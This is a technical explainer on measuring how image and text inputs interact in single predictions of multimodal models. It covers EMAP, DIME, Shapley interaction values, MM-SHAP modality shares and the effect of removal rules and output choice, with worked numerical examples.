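# Explaining how modalities interact in a single prediction of a trained multimodal model

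## What it means to explain one multimodal prediction

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction from several kinds of input, called modalities, such as images, text, sound recordings or tables of clinical values. The prediction might be a diagnosis based on a scan and a doctor's notes, or a score for how well a caption fits a picture. Explaining one such prediction means estimating how much of it comes from each modality alone and how much from their combination. Most of the research concerns images paired with text.

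*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. A photograph shows a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. LXMERT, a model trained to answer questions about images, is asked "What is the table made of?" and correctly answers "glass". It may have matched the word "table" to the table in the photograph, or it may have answered "glass" because the photograph is full of glass objects. In the second case, a wooden table with a bottle on it could produce the same answer. An ordinary heatmap, which colours the regions of the photograph that influenced the answer, marks both the table and the bottle. *DIME* then isolates the part of the output that depends on the photograph and the question together, and the heatmap for that part marks only the table.

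### Patches, tokens and trained models

Explanations at this level of detail need units smaller than a whole photograph. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the kind of neural network already standard for text, can classify images very well from a plain sequence of patches, which are small squares of the image. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 32-by-32-pixel squares has 49 patches.

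Models differ in where they combine the patches and words. A fusion model combines them inside the network, before it produces an output. In LXMERT, for example, cross-modal attention layers connect the image side and the language side (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022, *MM-SHAP*). A dual encoder processes the image and the text separately and combines them only in the last step. In CLIP, the best-known example, one network turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and the output is the similarity of the two vectors. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) gives this as s = g(a)ᵀh(b), where g encodes the image a and h encodes the caption b.

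The backbone is the trained model, or the trained encoders, whose weights stay fixed during the explanation. Post-hoc attribution assigns parts of the backbone's output to parts of its input without retraining the backbone. Many methods do this by running the backbone repeatedly on altered copies of one input and recording how the output changes. Others take derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

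### Why one heatmap per modality is not enough

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that it is misleading to explain each modality separately, with one method for images and another for text, and put the results side by side. Its example is a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and clinical notes. A heatmap marks the cloudy regions of the lungs, and a separate text explanation highlights "cough" in the notes. Both look medically sensible, but they are consistent with a model that combines the X-ray with the symptoms and also with one that relies on the word "cough" alone because it often accompanies pneumonia in the training data. A clinician who took the explanations at face value could mistakenly believe that the X-ray had confirmed the diagnosis.

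Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, using a film poster and a plot summary. A model may predict the genre from the piano in the poster together with the word "piano" in the summary, or mostly from the text, or it may predict "drama" from a face. These models would fail in different circumstances, and a list of important regions and words does not show which one made the prediction.

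This matters more because trained models do not reliably use all of their inputs. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that a method that ignored the image scored highly on an early challenge in visual question answering. Newer models still have this problem. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give the example of a vision-language model, which can still answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow. They scored each prediction of nine current models by how strongly the text, rather than the image, pushed it towards the answer the model gives with no image. On a benchmark built to expose the problem, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of predictions with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

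It is harder to establish whether people understand a model better once they can see its interactions. In *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), people predicted LXMERT's answers from explanations alone. They were right 55% of the time with importance scores for each modality, and 65% of the time when cross-modal interactions were added. But only three people worked in each condition, and on two other datasets the gain was smaller than the reported spread, so the better argument against separate heatmaps is an arithmetical one.

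### Additive and interactive functions

Hessel and Lee call a model multimodally additive if its output is a sum of one function of the image and one function of the text:

f(image, text) = f_I(image) + f_T(text)

In an additive model, a given photograph contributes the same amount to the score for "glass" whatever the question is. A system that averages the scores of an image classifier and a text classifier is additive, even though it takes both inputs. A function is interactive if it cannot be written as a sum of one term that depends only on the image and another that depends only on the text.

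Additive models cannot solve some tasks. Hessel and Lee built an artificial example using pairs of vectors that stand for image and text. The label depends on whether the hidden vectors behind them have a positive or a negative dot product (roughly, whether they point the same way), so neither vector alone determines the answer. A linear model, which is additive, reached 52.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, while a neural network reached 99.0%. However, a network that can learn interactions may learn simpler patterns if those are enough for its training data, so testing for interaction requires examining the trained model's outputs.

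For that one needs a value function, written v(S): the number the model returns when only the subset S of the input remains. A removal rule, such as a black image or a row of mask tokens, fills in for the rest. Suppose v is the probability of the answer "glass", with these invented values:

- v(nothing) = 0.1
- v(image) = 0.3
- v(text) = 0.4
- v(both) = 0.9

Alone, the photograph raises the probability by 0.2 and the question raises it by 0.3. If those were the only effects, the full input would give 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The model returns 0.9. The missing 0.3 is the cross-modal interaction, and one line of arithmetic, the second-order difference, recovers it:

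v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(nothing) = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3

For an additive function, all the terms in that line cancel and the result is zero. The result also measures how much one modality changes the effect of the other. Adding the photograph raises the output by 0.2 when the input is empty and by 0.5 when the question is already there, a difference of 0.3. The difference is the same if the question is added second, since it raises the output by 0.6 with the photograph and by 0.3 without it.

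The interaction can be negative. If v(both) were 0.4 instead of 0.9, the second-order difference would be −0.2, because the photograph adds 0.2 on its own but would add nothing when the question is already present.

The formula works for any two parts of the input, such as one patch i and one word j, in the presence of any set S of other parts:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

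The result usually depends on S. The word "table" and a patch of tabletop may interact strongly when the rest of the question is present and hardly at all when it is missing, so methods for pairs average over many such contexts. Liang and colleagues use the counterpart for smooth functions, the second derivative of the output with respect to one part of each modality, which is also zero for an additive model. A nonzero second-order difference shows that the model is not additive, but a zero does not show that it is additive, since the modalities may still interact on another photograph or under another removal rule.

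### Where the Shapley value puts the interaction

Many attribution methods give one number per part of the input and don't report interactions. Often that number is a Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants, or players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. In SHAP, the players are features of the input, and the proceeds are the model's output for one prediction.

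The idea is to add the players one at a time, record how much v rises as each one arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. For n players this gives player i the value

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two modalities there are only two orders. The photograph adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The question adds 0.3 or 0.6, so its value is 0.45. Together they make 0.8, exactly the distance from v(nothing) to v(both). Shapley values always add up in this way, which is a large part of their appeal.

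But 0.35 is 0.2 + 0.15, and 0.45 is 0.3 + 0.15. Each modality has absorbed half of the interaction, and nothing in the two final numbers reveals it. A second, purely additive model makes the loss plain:

| | Interactive model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(image) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| v(text) | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| v(both) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0.35 | 0.35 |
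| Shapley value of the text | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second-order difference | 0.3 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the Shapley values would take these for the same model.

The remedy is to compute the interaction separately and subtract it from the Shapley values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this for single predictions by replacing the list of Shapley values with a matrix. Each interaction is split equally between two cells, one for each order of the pair. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus the interaction cells in its row. In the example, the two interaction cells hold 0.15 each, and the main effects are 0.2 and 0.3, the separate effects from before. Halving the interaction is a convention that causes some confusion, since one source may report 0.15 where another reports 0.3 for the same model and input.

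Heatmaps over patches and words have the same defect on a larger scale. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) approximates a dual encoder's output by a sum of single-token terms and pair terms. It proves that reducing this sum to one score per token gives each token its own term plus a fixed fraction of every pair term it belongs to. The fraction equals the probability that the sampling procedure keeps a token, so it is again one half when that probability is one half.

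### Three different questions

Researchers use the word "explain" for at least three tasks, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

The simplest explanation measures how much each modality matters. Parcalabescu and Frank compute a Shapley value for every patch and word, take the absolute values, and report each modality's share of the total. Treating each modality in the four-number example as a single player gives the text 56% and the image 44%. They object to the older practice of deleting a modality and measuring the fall in accuracy. If the model was already wrong, accuracy cannot fall, so a photograph that strongly influenced the wrong answer appears to have had no influence. Their shares avoid that problem but do not show whether the modalities interacted, because the additive model in the table would have the same shares.

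Finding which patch and which word act together requires a score for each pair. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) arranges these scores in a grid with a row for every patch and a column for every word. Moeller and colleagues let the user select a phrase in a caption to see which image regions it interacts with, or select a region to see which words it interacts with. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the input. Baniecki and colleagues count 25,425 pairs, including 5,880 between a patch and a token, for a version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 text tokens.

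Finally, one can try to establish what kind of information the modalities hold about the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) distinguishes redundancy (information common to both modalities), uniqueness (information in one alone) and synergy (information available only from the two together). The Shapley papers also use the word "synergy", but often only to mean a positive second-order difference. The two can differ because a second-order difference describes how a model's output changes when parts of the input are removed, whether or not that output is right about the target.

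### Single inputs and whole datasets

Any of these questions can be about one input or many. A local score describes a single input, such as one photograph paired with one question. A global score summarises a dataset, which is useful for comparing two models or checking whether a benchmark requires both modalities, but it can misrepresent individual inputs. For example, if the interaction is +0.3 on half of the inputs and −0.3 on the other half, the average is zero even though the model combined its modalities on every input.

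The field began by measuring interactions across whole datasets. EMAP (Hessel and Lee, 2020) replaces a model's predictions across a dataset with the closest additive ones and measures how much accuracy drops. In 2022, DIME separated additive effects from interactions for single inputs, and MultiViz linked individual words to image regions. For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues credit InteractionLIME (2023) with pioneering the attribution of interactions between captions and images. InteractionLIME explained a simplified local approximation of CLIP, whereas their own 2024 method works directly on the trained model. At the end of 2024, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It expresses the interaction between whole modalities as a share of the model's behaviour. Work in 2025 produced MultiSHAP's grids of patches and words,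 the weighted interactions of Baniecki and colleagues, and, in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, estimates of redundancy, uniqueness and synergy for individual samples. By 2026 there were enough methods that researchers had begun to study their accuracy. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes. One had to work out spatial relations, while the other could succeed by matching words such as "red square" to shapes. Widely used explanation methods failed to tell the two models apart.

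## Choosing the output to explain and removing parts of the input

The four numbers in the glass-table example depend on which of the model's outputs we choose to explain and on what we put in place of the photograph or the question when v(S) leaves it out. Either choice can change the size of an interaction, and even its sign, for the same model and input.

### Logits, probabilities and similarity scores

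A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and this score can be any real number. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. With two possible answers, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This curve is steep near z = 0 and flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the logit is −3 with no input, −1 with the image alone, −1 with the text alone and 1 with both. Each modality adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so the second-order difference is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731, and their second-order difference is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24. This interaction comes entirely from the sigmoid, which is steeper between −1 and 1 than between −3 and −1, so the second modality added raises the probability more than the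 first.

A different starting point changes the result again, even though each modality still adds 2:

| Logits (nothing, image, text, both) | Interaction in logits | Probabilities | Interaction in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0.047, 0.269, 0.269, 0.731 | +0.24 |
| −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.119, 0.5, 0.5, 0.881 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.731, 0.953 | −0.24 |

The logit is the safer choice for determining whether the network combined evidence from different modalities, though there can be good reasons to explain probabilities, since people usually act on them. Hessel and Lee use logits. Wenderoth and colleagues use class probabilities, so some of the interaction they report may come from the nonlinear conversion of logits to probabilities.

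The same problem arises in medicine. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) study models that predict the survival of patients with glioma, a kind of brain tumour, from images of tissue slides and measurements of gene activity. The network returns the logarithm of a patient's risk. They explain this log-risk because converting it to risk requires an exponential, which turns sums into products. For example, log-risks of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 are additive, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, but the exponential converts them to risks of 1, 1.492, 1.822 and 2.718 and so creates an interaction of about 0.40.

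Explaining a single logit can mislead when there are several answers, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a photograph and a question together raised every answer's logit by the same amount, a single logit would show an interaction even though no probability had changed. Explaining the difference between two answers' logits avoids this problem.

For dual encoders, which have no answer classes, Baniecki and colleagues explain the similarity score multiplied by a constant that each model learned in training, about 100 for CLIP and 117 for SigLIP, a related dual encoder. Multiplying by a constant cannot create an interaction, but it scales every score, so raw interaction values from the two models are on different scales. Parcalabescu and Frank compare models whose outputs are different quantities. For CLIP they explain an absolute similarity score, while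 for LXMERT and ALBEF, another fusion model, they explain the probability that the image and the sentence match. The modality shares of these models could therefore differ partly because the outputs differ.

### Which answer to explain

When a prediction is correct, the predicted class and the true class are the same. When it is wrong, explaining the predicted class shows what led the model to its mistake, and explaining the true class shows what helped or hurt the right answer. The chosen class has to stay fixed while parts of the input are removed, or the four terms of the second-order difference will refer to different classes.

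Wang and Wang describe their output as the logit of the predicted answer but define it using the true answer, so it is unclear which logit they explain. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a white bottle top is orange. They blame strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. That explanation makes sense if the output is the logit for "orange", but if it is the logit for "white", the same interactions were pushing the model towards the right answer.

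The output to explain can be the model's whole distribution over answers instead of the score of one answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measure reliance on text by how far the parts in S move this distribution towards the one the model gives without the image. This measure doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They also tried a version based on the log-probability of the correct answer. On their benchmark of pictures that contradict common sense, the two versions separated right from wrong predictions about equally well, scoring 0.991 and 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is expected because the text-only answer is usually wrong on that benchmark, so moving away from it mostly means moving towards the correct answer. The two versions can give different results on ordinary photographs, where the text-only answer is often right.

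Accuracy is a poor output to explain, even when the model is right. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a picture of a dog paired with a caption about a cat. A model that uses both inputs reports a mismatch, which is correct. Without the picture, it still reports a mismatch and is still correct, so accuracy does not change and the picture appears irrelevant. A continuous match score can change even when accuracy does not.

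### What the model sees when a part is absent

The removal rules in common use give "absent" quite different meanings.

Parcalabescu and Frank, and also Wang and Wang, set the pixels of a removed patch to zero and replace a removed word with a mask token. The model therefore still receives a blank square or a mask token in place of each removed part. The square's colour depends on when the zeros are inserted. Image encoders normally begin by subtracting an average colour from each pixel, so zero is black before this step and roughly grey after it. Baniecki and colleagues insert their zeros after it. LXMERT and ALBEF learned to predict masked words during training, so for them a mask token marks a place where some word belongs. CLIP learned only to match captions with images, so the token has no such meaning for it.

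Attention masking removes tokens inside the transformer. Each token normally draws information from the others, using weights that the network computes for each input. Masking sets the weights on removed tokens to zero, so no other token can draw on them. Of the common removal rules, this comes closest to the tokens being absent. Baniecki and colleagues use it to remove words but keep the markers at the start and end of the caption.

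*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) masks patches in image classifiers by adding a large negative number to their attention scores from a chosen layer onwards. Its method identified the important patches better when masking began in an early layer. If masking begins late, a patch can pass its content to other patches before it is masked.

Parts of the input can also be replaced after an encoder has turned them into vectors, called embeddings. One option is a vector of zeros, which looks neutral, though the later layers may never have received one in training. Another is the average embedding over a dataset, which is usually closer to real data but may not resemble any actual example. With the average, removing a part of the input means replacing it with a typical value.

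Hessel and Lee replace the removed input with inputs from other samples. To find what a question contributes without its photograph, they pair the question with every photograph in the dataset and average the logits. This treats the missing photograph as unknown, since it could have been any of them. Each photograph is real, but most don't match the question, as when a question about a table is paired with a picture of a beach.

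### How strange inputs contaminate the interaction

Baniecki and colleagues note that an image with most of its patches masked becomes unrecognisable, and a caption with most of its words masked becomes ambiguous. Such inputs lie outside the training distribution, the range of examples the model learned from, so training did little to determine the model's output for them. This problem especially affects interactions, because only one of the four terms in the second-order difference, v(both), comes from an unaltered input.

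If a function is additive everywhere, the terms cancel and the measured interaction is zero, however odd the replacements for the image and text are, as long as neither replacement depends on the other modality. Swift and colleagues confirmed this with a model that adds two separate risk scores, where the measured interaction was below 10⁻¹⁵. A neural network can be additive on realistic inputs but not on masked ones, so the terms may not cancel.

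Write e(S) for the part of the output that comes only from the strangeness of the masked input. Since e(both) = 0, the error in the interaction is

e(nothing) − e(image) − e(text)

The error in the interaction disappears only if the error from masking both modalities equals the sum of the errors from masking each one. Take the additive logits −3, −1, −1 and 1 again, and suppose that any masking lowers the logit by an extra 0.5. The measured logits are then −3.5 with both modalities masked, −1.5 with either one masked, and 1 with neither masked, so the interaction is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. If only the completely masked input produces an error, that whole error is added to the interaction.

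The interaction between one patch and one word is averaged over contexts, which are the sets of other patches and words left in the input. The choice of average affects how much nearly empty contexts count. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight, so contexts with almost everything removed count as much as those that are almost complete. The p-weighted masking of Baniecki and colleagues can instead give more weight to fuller inputs.

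Even tests with a known right answer show small errors. Wenderoth and colleagues applied their interaction share to an artificial function whose interactions they knew in advance, which ruled out poor training as a cause of error. The share averaged 1.8% over single samples where it should have been 0%, and 96.9% where it should have been close to 100%. Calculated for the whole dataset, the shares were 0% and 99.7%. They think the likely cause is masking error, which averages out over many samples. Random replacements can cause such errors if each of the four terms uses a different draw, because then the terms don't cancel even for an additive function.

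### Marginal or conditional replacement

When replacement photographs come from real data, marginal replacement draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the question, while conditional replacement draws only photographs that plausibly go with the question. The choice makes little difference when the modalities are unrelated, but it can matter for captions and photographs, which are usually closely related.

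Consider a dataset in which half of the pairs are about dogs, and every photograph of a dog comes with a caption containing "dog". A model adds 1 if it sees a dog and another 1 if it reads "dog". For a dog pair, the two rules give:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 1 | 1 |
| v(image) | 1.5 | 2 |
| v(text) | 1.5 | 2 |
| v(both) | 2 | 2 |
| Second-order difference | 0 | −1 |

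The model is additive, but only marginal replacement shows this. Under conditional replacement, the dog photograph already implies the caption, so adding the caption does not change the prediction. The −1 reflects the overlap between photographs and captions in the data. Conditional replacement can even give credit to an input that the model ignores. If the model used only the caption, the photograph would still have a Shapley value of 0.25, because the photograph predicts the caption.

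One argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement creates mismatched pairs, such as dog captions with pictures of kitchens and invoices. The marginal average therefore depends on how the model handles combinations that may never occur in use, and two models could agree on every realistic pair and still have different marginal interactions. Conditional replacement is also the relevant choice for someone who wants to know what a photograph reveals about the model's likely output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but to compute it they assumed that features are independent, which makes the two kinds of average the same.

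Hessel and Lee use the marginal distribution and note that the statisticians Friedman and Hooker both argued for it. It is the better default for testing whether a trained model combines its modalities, because conditional replacement can find interactions even in an additive model. It is also easier to apply. Conditional replacement needs a second model to generate plausible photographs for a given question, or plausible patches for a partly hidden photograph, and the explanation then depends on that model too. For this reason, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues left inpainting, which fills gaps in an image with generated content, out of their comparison of removal rules.

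### How far the results move

Swift and colleagues compared three replacements for removed inputs in a model that combines tissue images and gene activity through attention. The interaction between the two modalities made up 3.03% of total absolute contributions with average embeddings, 3.51% with embeddings from randomly chosen patients, and 12.13% with zeros. They attribute the higher share with zeros to zeros being unlike any real embedding, and they advise checking high interaction scores in other work for the same effect. With average embeddings, the share ranged only from 3.0% to 4.8% across their four model designs, so using zeros changed it more than the choice of design did.

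Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six rules on Qwen3-VL-4B, a current vision-language model, using 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. A higher score means more reliance on the text.

| Replacement for image tokens | Mean score | Mean score, wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention masking | Distance from the text-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | −0.330 | +0.181 | – | 0.37 |
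| Blurred image | −0.363 | +0.138 | 0.982 | 3.14 |
| Grey image | −0.426 | −0.030 | 0.971 | 3.27 |
| Padding embedding | −0.439 | +0.034 | 0.986 | 1.45 |
| Black image | −0.570 | −0.148 | 0.986 | 2.72 |
| Average embedding | −0.608 | −0.154 | 0.947 | 1.38 |

The last column compares the model's answers after the rule has removed the whole image with its answers when given no image. Zero would mean the answers are identical. Attention masking comes closest to zero, while a black, grey or blurred image produces answers far from the text-only ones.

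The samples rank in nearly the same order under all six rules, so any of them can be used to find the predictions that rely most on text. The scores are less stable. The mean nearly doubles between the top and bottom rows, and for wrong answers it changes sign, so the choice of rule matters if zero is treated as the boundary between reliance on text and reliance on the image.

These scores come from Shapley values, and the ranking of whole samples can stay the same even if the ranking of interactions between individual patches and words changes. The test was also narrower for text than for images, because the black, grey and blurred rules all use attention masking for removed words. The two experiments also give conflicting evidence about which replacement is safe. Average embeddings gave almost the same result as real samples in the glioma model, where one vector represents a whole modality,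 but in Qwen3-VL-4B, where they replace individual tokens, they produced the scores that differed most from those of attention masking.

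## Separating whole modalities from their combined effect

An image and a question form only four subsets, so a few runs of the model are enough to compute their interaction exactly once the output and the removal rule are fixed. EMAP, DIME and InterSHAP all use this calculation, but they differ in what they substitute for a missing modality and in how they turn the result into an explanation.

### EMAP, step by step

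Hessel and Lee start from N image-text pairs and a trained model that returns logits. EMAP then works as follows:

1. Run the model on every text paired with every image, and store the N × N logits in a grid with one row per text and one column per image.
2. Average each row. This is the text's logit when the image could be any image in the dataset.
3. Average each column, which does the same for each image.
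4. Average the whole grid.
5. For each original pair, add its row average to its column average and subtract the grand average.

The subtraction is necessary because the row average and the column average each include the model's overall average. One equation in the paper adds the grand average instead, but the paper's algorithm, proof and worked example all subtract it. The worked example has three pairs, with the real pairs on the diagonal:

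| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | **−1.3** | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | **3.0** | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, EMAP gives −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, while the model gave −1.3. For the other two pairs, EMAP gives 2.1 and 0.5, while the model gave 3.0 and 0.7. Adding the grand average instead of subtracting it would change the first result to +0.4, which would change the predicted class.

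Hessel and Lee prove that no additive function has a smaller sum of squared differences from the model over all N² cells. The fitted values are also unique, but the separate text and image scores are not, because adding a constant to every text score and subtracting it from every image score leaves every total unchanged. When there are several classes, the same result holds for each class's logit.

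The method needs the mismatched pairs because interaction can be detected only when the same text is paired with different images. If every text appears with only one image, an additive function can fit the real pairs perfectly by assigning each text its pair's logit and each image zero.

### The leftover as an interaction value

Take a model that returns 1 when a caption matches a photograph and 0 when it does not:

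| | Dog photograph | Cat photograph | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a cat" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EMAP gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 in every cell, so the additive version does not distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones. The leftover (the model's output minus EMAP's) is +0.5 for each matched pair and −0.5 for each mismatched one.

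This leftover is again the second-order difference. For the dog pair, v(both) is 1, while v(text), v(image) and v(nothing) are the row, column and grand averages, all 0.5. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. EMAP was designed to test models on whole datasets, but it also gives an interaction value for each input.

That value depends on the rest of the dataset, in small part because each input is among its own replacements. If only the cat photograph and the cat caption could replace the dog ones, the interaction would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, four times as large. In general, including the original inputs among the replacements multiplies the interaction by (1 − 1/N)², where N is the number of pairs. This factor is 0.25 for two pairs but 0.996 for 500, so it matters only in small samples.

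The leftover depends on the make-up of the dataset, whatever its size. Suppose a model returns 1 if the photograph shows a dog and the caption mentions one, and 0 otherwise. If half of the photographs and half of the captions involve dogs, the leftover for a dog pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. If 90% of each do, it is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.01. The model and the input are the same in both cases, but in the second dataset a replacement photograph nearly always shows a dog too, so replacing the original changes little.

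An interaction can also be too weak to change the predicted class. In the half-and-half dataset, the additive scores are 0.75 for a pair with two dogs, 0.25 for a pair with one and −0.25 for a pair with none, so a threshold of 0.5 still classifies every pair correctly. With one yes-or-no feature per modality, additive scores with a threshold can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible logical rules. The other two depend on whether the features are the same or different. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules with three features per modality and found none that an additive model reproduced perfectly.

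For single inputs, they suggest looking for cases where EMAP changes the predicted class. One example is a tweet about a dog with eyebrows. The photograph is not centred on the dog, and the eyebrows may be hard to find without the caption. They warn against reading much into individual cases. Looking for changed classes also misses inputs like the second pair in the worked example, where the leftover is 0.9 but the class stays the same.

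### EMAP on models from 2020

On the artificial dot-product task, EMAP lowered the neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance, as expected when the answer depends only on the interaction. On two question-answering datasets balanced to make the image necessary, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% (VQA2) and from 60.3% to 41.0% (GQA). The additive versions still did much better than always giving the most common answer, which scored 23.4% and 18.1%. LXMERT therefore relied on interactions for many of its correct answers, but much of its accuracy came from the separate effects of image and question.

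The results were different on seven unbalanced tasks built from social media posts. On six of them, EMAP barely changed performance. In one Twitter sentiment task, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model. The EMAP version of the better model still scored 80.7%, so interactions explained little of its advantage. The one noticeable drop, from 53.4 to 51.0 F1, came in a task about how a tweet's text and picture relate. EMAP changed 14.5% of the predictions there, while retraining the same model with a different random seed changed 24.5%.

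Computing the grid takes a lot of computation. For LXMERT on the question-answering sets, Hessel and Lee averaged over 15 random samples of 500 inputs, and each sample needs 250,000 pairings.

### DIME: explaining each part separately

A leftover of 0.9 shows that a text and an image interacted, but not which parts of them did. DIME, by Lyu and colleagues, splits the model's logit into EMAP's additive part and the leftover, then explains each as if it were a separate model. The split is unique because DIME requires the leftover to average zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image.

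DIME produces its explanations with LIME, a widely used method from 2016. LIME divides an image into regions, repeatedly hides a random selection of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions were visible, and uses each region's weight as its score. For text, it does the same with words. DIME applies LIME to one modality at a time while holding the other fixed, which gives separate explanations of the additive and interactive parts for both the image and the text, four in total.

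Lyu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with two random vectors of ten numbers. The label depended on the sign of a total: the sum of all twenty numbers, which is additive, plus the dot product of the vectors, which is interactive. They trained a network to 97.3% accuracy and compared the explanations with the known rule on 1,000 inputs:

| Correlation with the true effect | DIME, additive part | DIME, interactive part | LIME alone |
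|---|---|---|---|
| First vector's own effect | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| Second vector's own effect | 0.979 | −0.003 | 0.675 |
| Interaction, from the first vector's side | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |
| Interaction, from the second vector's side | −0.003 | 0.947 | 0.654 |

LIME alone mixes the two effects, while DIME separates them almost completely. The task suits DIME, though, because the vectors are independent and have mean zero, so their dot product has no additive part. If the vectors had nonzero means, some of the product would count as additive, much as the dog interaction nearly vanished in a dataset full of dogs.

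In the test on real models, the image stayed the same and the question changed. The image's interactive explanation changed a lot for LXMERT (an average cosine distance of 0.808, where 0 means no change) and moderately for MDETR, a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes (0.295). The additive explanation hardly changed (0.001 for LXMERT and 0.005 for MDETR). The additive result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the additive image effect is by definition an average over many questions, so changing one question could hardly affect it.

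Five people with some background in machine learning then judged, for 52 questions, whether LXMERT had relied on the text, the image, their interaction or a mixture. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. They always saw the LIME explanations first, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the same question. Nobody knew what LXMERT had actually relied on, so the study could not measure whether the judgments were correct.

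The maps are most useful for finding particular mistakes. In one case LXMERT was asked about a dog's white paws, but the interactive map marked a nearby white cat. Such coincidences, where the model picks out the wrong object with the right property, made up 8 of the 118 cases the researchers could categorise. In another case the model failed to call a fire hydrant "silver and red", and the map showed its red tip counting against that answer, as if the tip were not part of the hydrant.

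A naive computation needs about S × N² runs per explanation, where S is the number of altered inputs that LIME uses. With S = 1,000 and N = 100, that is ten million runs. DIME avoids most of these runs by storing the N × N grid. When LIME alters one photograph, only that photograph's entries change, so each altered copy needs N new runs. DIME therefore needs 10,000 runs once to fill the grid, then 100,000 for each modality of each input explained.

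DIME has other limits. It needs a continuous logit, and it often failed on a model that returned only a discrete answer. It swaps whole modalities for real ones but hides regions within an image, and hiding regions brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank add that LIME's results can vary widely with how far from the original input it samples. The interaction map for a photograph shows which regions took part in the interaction, but not which words they interacted with.

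### MM-SHAP's shares

Parcalabescu and Frank call their method for computing modality shares MM-SHAP. If φⱼ is the estimated Shapley value of word or patch j, the text share is

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φⱼ| / ( Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ| )

The image share is the remainder. The method uses absolute values because a patch that lowers the output has still influenced it. So two patches with values of +0.3 and −0.3 add 0.6 to the image's total, even though their effects on the output cancel.

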